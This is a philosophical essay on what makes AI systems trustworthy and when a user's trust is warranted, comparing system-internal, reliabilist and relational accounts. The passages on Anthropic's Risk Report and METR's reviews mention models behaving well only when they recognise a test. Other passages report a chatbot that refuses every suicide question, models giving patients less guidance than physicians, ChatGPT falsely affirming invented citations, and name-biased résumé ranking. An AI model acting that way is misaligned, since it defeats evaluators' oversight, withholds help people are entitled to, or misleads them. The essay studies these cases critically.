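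Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user can tell its correct cases from its incorrect ones. Suppose two credit-scoring models are each right half the time on a yes-or-no question. One guesses at random, while the other is usually right about some groups of applicants and usually wrong about others. If an explanation reveals this pattern, a loan officer can rely on the second model for the first groups and ignore it for the rest. This fits a little awkwardly with Jacovi and colleagues' definition of trustworthiness as a capability of the model, since the change was in the loan officer's knowledge. They reply, in effect, that the explanation gives the AI a capability it lacked before. That works if the explanation comes with the system, but less well if the loan officer learned of the pattern from another source, such as a newspaper.

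On this account, trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the user's trust would change if the system's ability to keep the contract changed and everything else stayed the same. Suppose the doctor trusts the assistant because of its polished interface. Polished interfaces often come with good models, because well-funded developers tend to produce both. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, she would trust the assistant just as much, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent and never fails her.

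Researchers can measure people's trust in a model, then handicap the model, improve it or replace it with one that is always right, and measure their trust again. Jacovi and colleagues propose that the size of the change in trust indicates how far the original trust was warranted.

Under the bare definition, trust can be warranted even if only a large drop in the system's trustworthiness would change it. Suppose the doctor would lose trust in the assistant only if it began to miss half of all melanomas. Her trust counts as warranted because the assistant's trustworthiness affects it, yet she would keep using a version that missed a third of them. Jacovi and colleagues mention that warranted trust is sometimes called calibrated trust, but trust can be warranted without being calibrated, because warrant concerns where the doctor's trust comes from and calibration concerns whether she has the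 right amount of it.

### Seeing the reasoning or seeing the results

Warranted trust can have two kinds of cause. Jacovi and colleagues call trust intrinsic when it comes from the system's observable reasoning. The user has to understand how the system actually reached its output, and that reasoning has to match her existing idea of good reasoning. If a dermatologist learns that the assistant relied on a mole's irregular border, she can recognise this as a sensible ground for suspicion. Learning that it relied on the make of the camera would give her a reason to distrust it.

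A novice may gain no intrinsic trust even from a perfectly clear explanation. A small decision tree, for example, might classify a mole through a short series of yes-or-no questions. A layperson can follow every step and still not know whether a competent dermatologist would ask those questions. Simplifying the tree further won't help, because the layperson lacks knowledge of dermatology. Novices do have some relevant expectations, and almost anyone can see that a model should not judge what a text means by counting its commas. But such expectations mostly rule out absurd reasoning, so a novice could still miss less obvious mistakes in how a model classifies moles.

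Jacovi and colleagues add that patients can trust a doctor who cites studies they don't understand, as long as they know that the studies are respectable and agree with what the doctor says. This seems to blur the distinction, since the patients are relying on the studies' reputation rather than on reasoning they can follow.

Even an expert has to know that the explanation is accurate. The explanation often comes from a second, simpler program that approximates the first, and Durán and Pozzi point out that this program may be biased or leave out something important. A third program could check the second, but then someone would have to check the third. Durán and Pozzi call this the transparency regress. It can end with a program simple enough for people to audit themselves, or with a decision to accept some program as reliable. A good reason for that decision would presumably be that the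 program has done well in tests, in which case trust in the system's reasoning depends on trust in test results.

Jacovi and colleagues use "extrinsic" for trust that comes from a system's behaviour, and compare it to trust in a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. It can come from an expert's opinion, from results since the system went into use, or from test sets, collections of cases with known answers. They describe extrinsic trust as essentially trust in the evaluation scheme, so the evaluation has to be trustworthy as well as the model. Results from actual use are realistic, but often nobody knows the right answers. A doctor who sends a patient home may never learn what the mole was. Test sets come with answers, and testers can design them for one contract, such as equal performance for patients of different races. But the test cases may not resemble the ones this doctor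 sees.

A test also has to measure what the contract is about. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports an example from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A chatbot that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would fail a person in crisis. Users who trusted the chatbot to help such a person because of its score would be relying on a test that didn't measure help.

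*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) is less favourable to extrinsic trust. It treats intrinsic trust as closely tied to a system's actual trustworthiness, and extrinsic trust as the product of features that could in principle be separated from it. It places both expert testimony and performance on specific test sets towards the extrinsic end. This slightly underrates tests, since some are much harder to fake than others. The important question for the user is how often an untrustworthy system would pass the same test or receive the same expert endorsement.

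### What a badge is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that 80% of diagnostic systems are trustworthy. A quality badge appears on 95% of the trustworthy systems and 60% of the rest. 95% of the trustworthy systems also pass a demanding test, compared with 10% of the rest. The doctor knows all this but nothing else about the system in front of her.

Out of 1,000 systems, 800 are trustworthy and 200 are not. The badge appears on 760 of the trustworthy systems and 120 of the untrustworthy ones. If a user's system has the badge, the probability that it is trustworthy is 760 out of 880, or 86%. If it passes the test, the probability is 760 out of 780, or 97%.

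| Sign | Trustworthy systems with it | Other systems with it | Confidence if present | Confidence if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badge | 95% | 60% | 86% | 33% |
| Passed test | 95% | 10% | 97% | 18% |

The badge and the test are equally good at recognising trustworthy systems, and differ only in how often untrustworthy systems get the badge or pass the test. Since the doctor was already 80% confident, the badge should raise her confidence only slightly. A missing badge would tell her far more, and should lower her confidence to 33%. The justified level of confidence also depends on the starting point. If only 20% of systems were trustworthy, a badge would justify a confidence of 28% and a passed test 70%.

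A polished screen is like the badge. Jacovi and colleagues would call trust based on it unwarranted, although by the arithmetic it is weak evidence that the system can be trusted. These two judgments are compatible. A doctor who is 86% confident because of the badge is right about badged systems in general, but her confidence would stay the same if her own system got worse and kept its badge.

Users are rarely told how often untrustworthy systems get through, and experts may not know either. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, roughly the danger that its models act on aims nobody meant them to have, and concludes that the risk was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at the evaluation group METR, examined that part in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's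 Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

The distinction in the table also explains how someone can accept a conclusion while doubting the methods behind it. If an assessment would find low risk almost as often for dangerous models as for safe ones, its finding is about as weak as evidence as the badge. Jurkovic and colleagues did not claim that the assessment was that weak, only that they could not be confident it was much better. They had a separate reason to think the risk was low, which was that the models' abilities were still limited. A reader who trusts the models because the assessment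 came out well holds the same belief for a poorer reason.

Anthropic lists some ways its assessment could go wrong. One is that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass, and the figure in the table for untrustworthy systems would rise.

The review also had limits. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which someone with only the public version could not have discovered.

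In a companion review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from AI that automates research and development. But it judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This illustrates why Jacovi and colleagues want contracts to be explicit. A reader could be justified in trusting Anthropic's statement that the risk is low, but not in trusting that no model has crossed the threshold.

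### Reliable systems and reliable assessments

A doctor between appointments cannot do what METR's reviewers did. Reliabilists think she may not have to, because the assistant's reliability can justify her belief in its recommendation. Durán and Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in 2018, calling it computational reliabilism, and Durán and Jongsma later extended it to medical AI. Four kinds of evidence can support the claim that the assistant is reliable: checks that the program works as intended, tests of how it performs under changed conditions, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. The algorithm can stay opaque, so this approach avoids the transparency regress.

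Ferrario argues in *Through the Sands of Time* that computational reliabilism is circular without a separate explanation of what makes a prediction worthy of trust, because it describes a reliable AI as one that tends to give such predictions. Replacing "worthy of trust" with "accurate" would avoid the circularity, but the account would then cover only one of the properties people want from a trustworthy system.

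A system's measured reliability also depends on which cases are counted. In *Over what range should reliabilists measure reliability?* (2024), Buijsman asks how wide a range of an algorithm's outputs is relevant to the justification of a particular belief. If the assistant is right about 94 moles in 100 overall but only 80 in 100 on dark skin, its reliability for a dark-skinned patient could be either figure. The figure for dark skin seems more relevant, but if the group is narrowed far enough, it contains only this patient, and there is no rate to measure.

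*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* raises a more practical objection to computational reliabilism. People who act on a system's results cannot simply assume the results are correct, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. The paper considers the theory a good starting point but unsatisfactory for people who have to assess a system responsibly. The doctor could fairly say that the theory explains what would justify her belief, but not how to find out whether she has that justification.

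Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, therefore asks whether the user's way of assessing the system is reliable. The account concerns credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1, because a doctor is seldom simply certain that a system is or isn't trustworthy. It has three steps:

1. At any time, there is an objective probability that a system of this kind is trustworthy. To give this a meaning, Ferrario imagines many deployed copies of the system and a minimum standard that each copy either meets or fails.
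2. A user's credence is vindicated if it equals that probability. If the probability is 0.9, a doctor who is 90% confident has it exactly right.
3. Her credence is justified if and only if it comes from a reliable process of assessment, one that tends to produce a high proportion of credences that are vindicated or nearly so.

If the correct credence is 0.9, a doctor who guesses 0.9 has a vindicated credence but not a justified one. Another doctor might arrive at 0.6 by a normally reliable method that gives the wrong result this time, and her credence would be justified although it is wrong.

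How close counts as "nearly" depends on a margin of error, ε. Ferrario measures the reliability of an assessment process by scoring each credence on its distance from the objective probability, averaging the scores, and dividing the average by 1 + ε. Suppose the probability is 0.9 and four doctors who use the same method arrive at 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.5. On the simplest scoring rule, which subtracts the distance from 1, they score 0.95, 1, 0.95 and 0.6, an average of 0.875. With a margin of 0.05, the reliability of their method is about 0.83. (The formula never counts how many doctors fall within the margin, so it doesn't quite measure the "high proportion" in the definition.)

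The main difficulty is that the objective probability is generally unknown, as Ferrario accepts. Ferrario suggests estimating it from evidence such as past malfunctions and earlier measurements. Software complicates this because copies of the assistant run the same code, so a faulty version could make all of them fail at once, whereas copies of a car engine can fail one by one. The assistant would still perform differently in different clinics, but a doctor mostly wants to know about the copy in her own clinic.

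Ferrario's account rightly ties justification to how the user came to trust the system. Two doctors may have the same confidence in the same assistant, one because she tried it on fifty cases with known diagnoses and the other because she liked the advertisement. Computational reliabilism treats their beliefs in the assistant's recommendations alike, as long as the assistant is reliable. On Ferrario's account, only the first doctor is likely to be justified in her confidence. The account is still externalist, because she doesn't have to know that her method is reliable.

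### Following a cue from system to user

A theory of reliable assessment must describe how assessments go wrong. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) does this with its trustworthiness assessment model (TrAM), which it adapts from psychological research on how people judge one another. People can't directly observe how extraverted a stranger is, so they infer it from cues such as talkativeness and colourful clothes. Users likewise infer a system's trustworthiness from cues such as accuracy figures, explanations, labels and the look of the screen. The accuracy of their judgement depends on whether the cues are relevant and available, and on whether users detect them and interpret them correctly.

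Suppose, using Schlicker and colleagues' illustrative figures, that the doctor's assistant classifies melanomas with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. For a doctor with many dark-skinned patients, the 80% figure is a highly relevant cue. A friendly, humanlike manner is much less relevant because developers can give it to any system, but it can still increase people's trust.

The manufacturer might publish only the average, in which case the doctor cannot work out the 80% figure, however careful she is. If the manufacturer does publish the figure, it may be behind an inconspicuous link that she has no time to notice. If she does read it, she still has to give it the right weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite research suggesting that laypeople's views of a system depend more on a few personal experiences than on large-scale tests, and that errors affect those views more when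 they come early. A doctor who has just seen twenty sensible recommendations in a row might make the same mistake and disregard the 80% figure.

Fixing one point where a cue gets lost may therefore achieve nothing if the cue is also lost at another. A law requiring manufacturers to publish accuracy by skin colour would make the figure available but would not give the doctor time to read it.

Much of the evidence users rely on is somebody else's assessment of the system. Schlicker and colleagues call this a secondary cue, while a primary cue comes directly from the system. The designers might test the assistant and report only its overall accuracy to a certification body. The certification body awards a label, a manager buys the assistant because of the label, and the doctor notices that her colleagues seem happy with it. Each saves time by relying on the one before, but they apply different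 standards. The certifier may have asked whether the assistant was good enough on average, while the doctor takes the label to mean that it is good enough for her patients. Such mismatches can arise without anyone lying, although people sometimes do lie, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

In their model, Schlicker and colleagues separate actual from perceived trustworthiness, but they define even actual trustworthiness relative to the user's own standards. If users want a system that does better than they would alone, a novice might find 85% accuracy enough while an expert requires 95%. A system that is 85% accurate is then actually trustworthy for the novice but not for the expert. They accept that a user can make the system more trustworthy by lowering her standards, an odd result that also follows from ISO/IEC's definition.

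This doesn't make trustworthiness a matter of opinion, because the doctor can be wrong about whether the assistant meets her standards. The model also includes "system characteristics", such as accuracy on a given dataset, which do not depend on the user. A defender of the system-internal account could say that trustworthiness requires only these characteristics and an explicit contract, and that the model's "actual trustworthiness" is really suitability for a particular person.

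### Whether trustworthiness collapses into being perceived as trustworthy

Bisconti, Aquilino and colleagues, in *A Formal Account of AI Trustworthiness*, go further and make perception part of trustworthiness itself. They start from the ISO/IEC definition, whose notes describe trustworthiness as an attribute. They take "attribute" to mean a quality that an observer assigns, and conclude that a system is trustworthy when stakeholders attribute trustworthiness to it because it has met their expectations. This argument relies heavily on their reading of "attribute", which can also mean a property that a thing has whether or not anyone assigns it, such as a building's height.

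Their formula for overall trustworthiness is

T = 1 / (1 + |Tᵢ − Tₚ|)

where Tᵢ is intrinsic trustworthiness and Tₚ is perceived trustworthiness. Intrinsic trustworthiness is the share of the qualities needed for the task that the system actually has. Perceived trustworthiness depends on how well the behaviour people observe matches the behaviour they expected. It is the ratio of the one to the other, multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the mismatch grows. Expectations depend in turn on how transparent the system seems, whether its way of working seems to come from humans or from the machine, and whether a human oversees it.

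The formula gives strange results if we read T as trustworthiness. A system that has none of the qualities it needs, and that everyone recognises as useless, has Tᵢ = 0 and Tₚ = 0, so it gets the highest possible score, T = 1, as does an excellent system that people recognise as excellent. A good system that people wrongly distrust (Tᵢ = 0.9, Tₚ = 0.2) scores about 0.59, and so does a poor system that people wrongly trust (Tᵢ = 0.2, Tₚ = 0.9), although for a patient with a melanoma, trusting the poor system is usually much worse than distrusting the good one.

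T measures calibration, or how closely perception matches reality. The formula makes sense for that purpose, and it does not reduce trustworthiness to perception. A company that improves its image without improving its product pushes Tₚ above Tᵢ and lowers its score.

Bisconti and colleagues' argument risks reducing being trustworthy to seeming trustworthy. They claim that to attain trustworthiness, a system must behave in ways that create a sense of transparency and demonstrate human oversight in the eyes of the observer. If that were the only requirement, a manufacturer could make its assistant trustworthy with a convincing photograph of a supervising dermatologist who does not exist. They rule this out by also requiring the system to have the qualities that its behaviour suggests. But they call the sharp line between intrinsic and perceived trustworthiness epistemologically contentious,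 because human designers choose which characteristics count as intrinsic. That seems to be a mistake, since engineers also choose how thick to make a bridge, yet whether it can hold a lorry is still a fact about the bridge.

Bisconti and colleagues list several limitations, among them that the formula is static and that it ignores differences between stakeholders, such as a physician and a patient. They also describe trustworthiness as fundamentally relational, but that need not be the cause of the strange results, because the relation between a user and a system includes more than how the system looks to her. Whether the doctor could spot a bad recommendation, or get someone to correct it, is a fact about her and the assistant together, and she can be as wrong about it as about the assistant's accuracy.

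## The view that trustworthiness belongs to the relation between user and system

Suppose a second doctor, who worked in dermatology for some years, joins the practice. Both doctors look at the same mole, and the assistant gives them the same answer. It recommends an urgent referral because the mole has an irregular border, and it links to a clinical guideline. The second doctor can see the irregular border for herself and knows the guideline well. The first doctor sees only a brown mark and has no time to open the link. On a relational account, the assistant may deserve the second doctor's trust but not the first doctor's.

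Karnatak and colleagues develop this account for generative AI. They define a trustworthy system as one that provides the conditions under which a user has adequate grounds for relying on an output or holding back. They therefore assess one user and one output at a time, whereas developers usually test a system for properties such as accuracy and fairness without asking what a given user can do with its answers. Researchers who study how people use AI mostly check whether users accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. By that measure, someone who accepts a correct answer because the screen made agreeing easy does as well as someone who accepts it after examining the evidence. Karnatak and colleagues think that only the person who examined the evidence has adequate grounds.

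### From human testimony to three conditions

Generative systems answer in fluent sentences, which users may treat much as they would another person's word. Karnatak and colleagues therefore start from what makes a person's word worth relying on. They take two requirements from social epistemology, the study of how people gain knowledge from one another. A good source must be competent, and it must respond to the situation and needs of the people who depend on it, which they call audience-orientation. They ask whether an AI system's outputs work as if it had these qualities, without supposing that the system believes or intends anything.

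Tests of competence usually measure how often a source is right, but a source that is right on average can still fail to recognise a case it cannot judge reliably. Karnatak and colleagues therefore also require second-order competence, the ability to recognise the limits of one's own reliability, which they call epistemic humility when the source is an AI. They cite MetaMedQA, a benchmark by Griot and colleagues that tests whether models detect that the correct answer is missing from a list of options. Models with high accuracy on standard medical questions did not reliably have this ability.

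Two more conditions follow from audience-orientation. The first is epistemic access. The audience must be able to evaluate what the source offers, so users need a practical ability to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an output. The second is that the source must treat its audience as people who know things themselves. Karnatak and colleagues call this condition resistance to epistemic injustice, after Fricker's term for cases in which prejudice lowers the credibility people are given.

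The access condition draws on Edward Craig's idea of the good informant, which Kusch and McKenna explain and defend in *The Genealogical Method in Epistemology*. Craig imagines a small community whose members depend on one another for information. Someone who wants to know whether a tiger is approaching needs an informant who is likely enough, for her purposes, to be right, is within reach, and speaks in a way she understands. She also needs some sign that identifies the informant, such as the informant's position at the top of a tree. At this stage, a good informant is always good for a particular inquirer.

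Craig's account gives the access condition only limited support. Kusch and McKenna stress that Craig's list of features is not a set of necessary and sufficient conditions, since people can still use the concept when some features are missing. Craig also accepts that someone may know a thing without being a good informant about it. For example, a witness whom nobody can find still knows what happened. Karnatak and colleagues treat access as strictly necessary, so they need a further argument for that requirement.

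### What the conditions require

Each condition has parts, seven in all. Applied to the doctor's assistant, they come to roughly this:

| Condition | Part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | Warnings a user can act on | A notice that the photograph is too dark, with a request for another |
| Humility | Warnings that persist | The same notice when the doctor asks for confirmation |
| Access | Verifiable link between claim and evidence | A cited guideline that really does recommend referral for such moles |
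| Access | Inspectable retrieval | A way to see why the assistant selected that guideline and whether others disagree |
| Access | Contestability | A way to challenge the recommendation and have it corrected |
| Resistance | Equal credibility | The same weight for the same history, whatever name is on the file |
| Resistance | Adequate recognition | Useful guidance for a patient who asks, as well as for a doctor |

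Both parts of humility were missing in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which two lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT's answers carried no warning, and when one of the lawyers asked whether the decisions were real, it replied that they were. Karnatak and colleagues fault both the system and the lawyers, whom the court sanctioned.

Whether a warning works also depends on how users interpret it. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a system for policy research that over 2,200 professionals used. When it drew on about 50 reports, it declined to answer 40–70% of the time, and users took this as a sign that it worked poorly. Once it drew on more than 4,000 World Bank reports, it declined less than 10% of the time, and users began to read a refusal as a judgement that the evidence was too thin. The system had improved, so users were partly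 responding to a real change. Still, they could learn little about the evidence from a refusal while they took it for incompetence.

### A failure of access in legal research

Karnatak and colleagues' clearest case of failed access concerns three legal research tools: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. These tools look up legal sources and generate answers that cite them, so a lawyer seems to have what she needs to check each claim. In 2025, Magesh and colleagues published a preregistered evaluation of the tools, meaning that they fixed their plan in advance. The versions they tested hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of the hallucinated responses cited sources that did not exist, and others cited real sources that did not support the claims beside them.

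A lawyer can reject an invented case fairly easily, because she won't find it when she looks for it. A real case cited for the wrong point takes longer to reject. She has to open the judgment and work out whether the cited passage states the court's ruling or only a non-binding remark. Then she has to check that the ruling is relevant and still good law, and compare it with what the tool claimed. By then she has done much of the research the tool was supposed to save her.

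Karnatak and colleagues conclude only that one part of access failed, the verifiable link between claim and evidence. Magesh and colleagues did not test whether lawyers could see why a tool had chosen its sources or get an answer corrected. They also did not assess how the tools expressed uncertainty, so the results do not settle whether the tools showed humility. Karnatak and colleagues say it would count against their diagnosis if sources consistently supported the claims that mattered, representative lawyers could verify them in a realistic amount of time, and there were an effective way to get errors corrected. Occasional errors would not then amount to a failure of access.

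This standard is sensible, but the figures from the evaluation do not show how far the tools fell short of it. An ordinary accuracy test can detect when a source fails to support a claim, because that is a fact about the output. Who would notice the failure is a relational question. A specialist in the relevant area of law might recognise the misused case at once, while a trainee might need an afternoon, but the evaluation did not measure how long either would take.

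### Thresholds instead of averages

Karnatak and colleagues hold that each condition is necessary, so doing well on one cannot make up for failing another. Suppose an evaluator scores systems from 0 to 1 on each condition and the situation requires at least 0.6 on each. A system that scores 0.9 for humility, 0.9 for resistance and 0.3 for access fails despite averaging 0.7, while one that scores 0.65 on all three passes. The argument is that a system could satisfy any two of the conditions and still have a serious defect. For example, it might state its limits clearly and respect what users know, but present its answers in a form that they cannot examine.

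This partly settles how to compare a more accurate version of the assistant with one that explains itself better, which lists of properties leave open. If the more accurate version's explanations fall below the threshold for access, it is not trustworthy, however accurate it is. But if both versions clear every threshold, the framework gives no way to tell which is more trustworthy. Accuracy is not one of the three conditions, but Karnatak and colleagues presuppose it. That makes it a fourth requirement, which testers can check by examining the system alone.

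The insistence on access looks too strict in some cases. Doctors act on blood test results without inspecting the machine that produced them, and they seem right to do so because they know that the laboratory is accredited and its error rates are low. Karnatak and colleagues say that their framework applies less to outputs that serve only as low-stakes data points, but a blood test can be a matter of life and death. They do allow, however, that where a company cannot disclose how its system works, audits, evidence summaries or ways to contest an output might take the place of full disclosure. If an audit can do this, good evidence that the system is reliable may be enough to give a user adequate grounds. The condition is then more plausible, but also much closer to what defenders of system testing already recommend.

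Resistance to epistemic injustice raises a different difficulty, because it protects people other than the user. Karnatak and colleagues discuss IatroBench, Gringras's benchmark of six models on 60 clinical scenarios. In 22 scenarios, Gringras presented the same clinical facts both as a patient's question and as a physician's consultation. Across the five models compared, the physician's version received more complete guidance. In one example, a psychiatrist was given detailed advice on reducing a dose safely, while a patient with the same problem was told to see a professional.

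The patient has a fair complaint, and cannot tell whether the model was unable or unwilling to help. But someone else's poorer answer does not weaken the psychiatrist's grounds for relying on the advice. In hiring, injustice to others does weaken the user's grounds. Wilson and Caliskan tested three models on 554 résumés, changing only the names, and the models favoured White-associated names in 85.1% of the racial comparisons. A recruiter who takes such a ranking as evidence of merit has worse evidence than she thinks. The condition therefore belongs in an account of warranted reliance when prejudice distorts what the user sees. In other cases it is a requirement of justice, and a system that fails it may wrong people without giving the user less reason to believe what it tells her.

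### Trust as a moral relationship

Someone could have every opportunity to check an AI system and still object to trusting the people behind it. Isaac (2025), in *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, distinguishes a moral conception of trust, which expects qualities such as honesty and benevolence, from an epistemic one, which expects knowledge and truthfulness. Isaac thinks that only the epistemic conception fits AI, since the moral one seems to require a moral agent. (Isaac also thinks that trust in AI is collective and extends to the whole process behind an output, which fits poorly with Karnatak and colleagues' focus on one user and one output.)

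Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, defend a moral version of the relational view that largely avoids Isaac's objection, because they count developers among the parties whom people trust. They draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy according to which people become persons through their relationships with others. On their account, trust obliges the trusted party to live up to expectations and the person who trusts to accept being vulnerable. Their four principles are communitarianism, respect for others, integrity, and design publicity, which means openly explaining and justifying how a system came to be designed as it is.

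Amugongo and colleagues illustrate the principles with a system that advises clinicians on antibiotics. Patients, clinicians, pharmacists and developers would meet before anyone built it to agree on its purpose and on what success meant, perhaps fewer inappropriate prescriptions without longer delays in treatment. After release, clinicians would have a dashboard showing how often the system failed. If a bad recommendation harmed a patient, the team responsible would have to admit the failure, investigate it and work to repair the relationship. Amugongo and colleagues have not tested any of this, and they acknowledge that they offer no metrics for evaluating trust.

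The same system can be trustworthy on the moral version and untrustworthy on the epistemic version, or the reverse. Suppose the manufacturer trained the doctor's assistant on photographs taken from patients' records without their consent. The dermatology-trained colleague could still check every recommendation, so the assistant might satisfy her epistemic needs. But Amugongo and colleagues would say that the manufacturer had violated the respect on which trust depends. Conversely, a manufacturer could consult patients for years, treat them honestly, and produce an assistant whose recommendations no general practitioner could evaluate.

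### Social and mixed versions

Broniatowski, Joubin and colleagues (2026) describe relational trust more broadly in *The epistemologies of trust*, which grew out of discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University. They identify four worldviews and argue that people cannot agree on what "trustworthy AI" means because their worldviews differ. The technocratic worldview treats trust as a matter of measurement, the relational one treats it as a matter of agency and a social contract, the critical one sets it against power, and the pragmatic one is about everyday verification. They call trust a boundary object, a sociologists' term for something that several groups share but interpret differently, and recommend continuing to use all four worldviews.

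According to *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026), a summary by the university's Elliott School, Joubin argues that trust is a dynamic between the user and AI applications and emerges as people take part in shared processes. Someone who thinks trustworthiness lies in the system alone could accept all of this, because both sides agree that trust is a relation and disagree about trustworthiness.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, do discuss trustworthiness, and their position is mixed. Most of the authors work at Google DeepMind, and they are interested in AI agents that pursue knowledge with little human supervision. They want such agents to have three properties:

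- **Competence.** An agent should be able to tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and keep its knowledge up to date. If it learns that there is a new pope, it should revise what it holds about the Church's likely views.
- **Falsifiability.** An agent should give an honest account of the evidence and steps behind a conclusion, and state the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold.
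- **Epistemic virtue.** An agent should behave truthfully, acknowledge what it doesn't know, and look for evidence against its own conclusions.

These are properties of the agent, but Marchal and colleagues add that trustworthiness is also "conferred by the socio-technical systems in which it is embedded". Human experts owe some of their credibility to peer review and penalties for dishonesty. AI agents would need counterparts, such as secure credentials that identify an agent and its developer, signed records of where a piece of content came from, and a public that knows how to question what it reads.

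"Conferred" could mean several things here. If the prospect of exposure makes a scientist more careful, an institution has helped make the scientist trustworthy. If a signed record shows readers which agent wrote a report, it gives them evidence about the agent's trustworthiness. In both cases, trustworthiness can still lie entirely in the scientist or the agent. It would lie partly outside them if institutions conferred it as a state confers authority on a judge, but Marchal and colleagues don't argue for anything so strong. Credentials and records are also the same for everyone, so they don't explain why the two doctors should reach different verdicts on one assistant.

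### The argument from two users

Karnatak and colleagues do not set out their case in numbered premises, but the central argument for their view can take this form:

1. Two people can use the same system and get the same output, although only one of them is in a position to judge that output on adequate grounds.
2. Since the system and the output are the same, the difference must come from the users or their circumstances.
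3. So the system's properties do not settle whether a user can rely on it with adequate grounds.
4. A system is epistemically trustworthy for a user if and only if it puts her in a position to rely on its outputs, or hold back, on adequate grounds.
5. So the system's properties do not settle whether it is epistemically trustworthy for her.

The two doctors seem to be an example of premise 1, but a reliabilist might not accept it. If the assistant is right about 94 moles in 100, both doctors get their beliefs from the same reliable source, and on a simple version of reliabilism both beliefs are justified. However, each doctor is part of the process that produces her belief. Suppose the doctor accepts every recommendation, while her colleague spots four of the six errors and never overrules a correct recommendation. The doctor ends up right 94 times in 100 and her colleague 98 times. If the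 stakes require 97, only the colleague's way of using the assistant is reliable enough. Premise 1 is therefore compatible with reliabilism, provided that users differ in how well they catch errors. (Inspecting an output does not guarantee this. If the colleague also overruled seven correct recommendations, she would be right only 91 times, and would have done better to trust the assistant blindly.)

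Defenders of the system-internal account can accept everything down to step 3. They already distinguish being trustworthy from being someone others have good reason to trust. Kelp and Simion illustrate this distinction with a trustworthy neighbour who is framed by a practical joker. Defenders will say that the assistant is equally trustworthy for both doctors, but that one doctor is better placed to recognise it.

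So the argument depends on premise 4, which is close to a definition. The best reason to accept it is practical. A doctor has to answer for her decision, and a recommendation she cannot assess does little to help her justify it, even if the recommendation is correct. This is a reason to care whether users have adequate grounds, but it does not show that "trustworthiness" is the right name for having such grounds. Craig's unfindable witness suggests that it may not be, since people who can't make use of a source do not usually conclude that something is wrong with it.

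### Whether being open to inspection is a property of the system

A defender of the system-internal account can also try to absorb the relational view by arguing that "can be inspected by users of kind U" is itself a property of the system. Solubility in water is a property of sugar, even though it takes water to reveal it. Similarly, the assistant may have the property that a doctor trained in dermatology can check its recommendations in five minutes, but lack the property that an ordinary general practitioner can. Both facts hold regardless of who is currently using the assistant.

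Existing system-centred accounts can include properties of this kind. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) builds on Jacovi and colleagues' idea of contracts, which designers typically specify. A designer could add a contract that general practitioners with ten minutes to spare can verify the main reason for nine out of ten recommendations. Testers could then recruit general practitioners and test whether the assistant meets the contract before it is released.

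Philosophers have treated trustworthiness between people in a similar way. Alfano and Huijts, in *Trust in Institutions and Governance*, start from Karen Jones's definition of trustworthiness towards a particular partner. Jones also describes a richer kind, which requires a person to signal reliably to that partner what the partner can count on them for. Alfano and Huijts generalise this into "global" rich trustworthiness, which describes how a person is disposed towards other people in general. It comes in degrees, because nobody could be trustworthy in this way towards everyone.

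The reply partly succeeds, because a fact can mention users and still be a fact about the system. Karnatak and colleagues have little reason to deny this. They define humility and resistance as capacities of the system, and they call their three conditions together the "system-side condition" for warranted reliance. An engineer who rejected the relational account altogether could still use their framework as a specification.

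But the reply does not settle whether this doctor has adequate grounds today, because that also depends on whether she belongs to kind U. If U is simply "general practitioners", some members of U will be able to check the assistant's answers and others won't. To get a definite verdict for each user, the defender has to define U more narrowly, by including details such as the user's training, her subscription to the journal that published the guideline, and the length of her appointments. Suppose the practice then cuts appointments from fifteen minutes to ten. The assistant is still open to inspection by doctors with fifteen minutes, but no doctor at the practice now has that long, and nobody could discover this by examining the assistant again.

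Contestability is even harder to treat as a property of software. The assistant can include a "disagree" button, but a challenge can succeed on its merits only if somebody considers it and can change the result. Someone who believes trustworthiness lies in the system alone could count the manufacturer's review team and the hospital's complaints procedure as parts of the system. That would technically preserve their view, but it would also grant much of what people with a relational view were asking for.

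### What remains in dispute

Suppose the practice sends the doctor on a dermatology course, and afterwards she can check the assistant's recommendations as well as her colleague can. On the relational account, the assistant has become more trustworthy for her, while on the system-internal account its trustworthiness is unchanged and she has become a better judge of it. Both sides agree on what has happened and that the course was a good idea, so to that extent they disagree about the meaning of the word "trustworthy".

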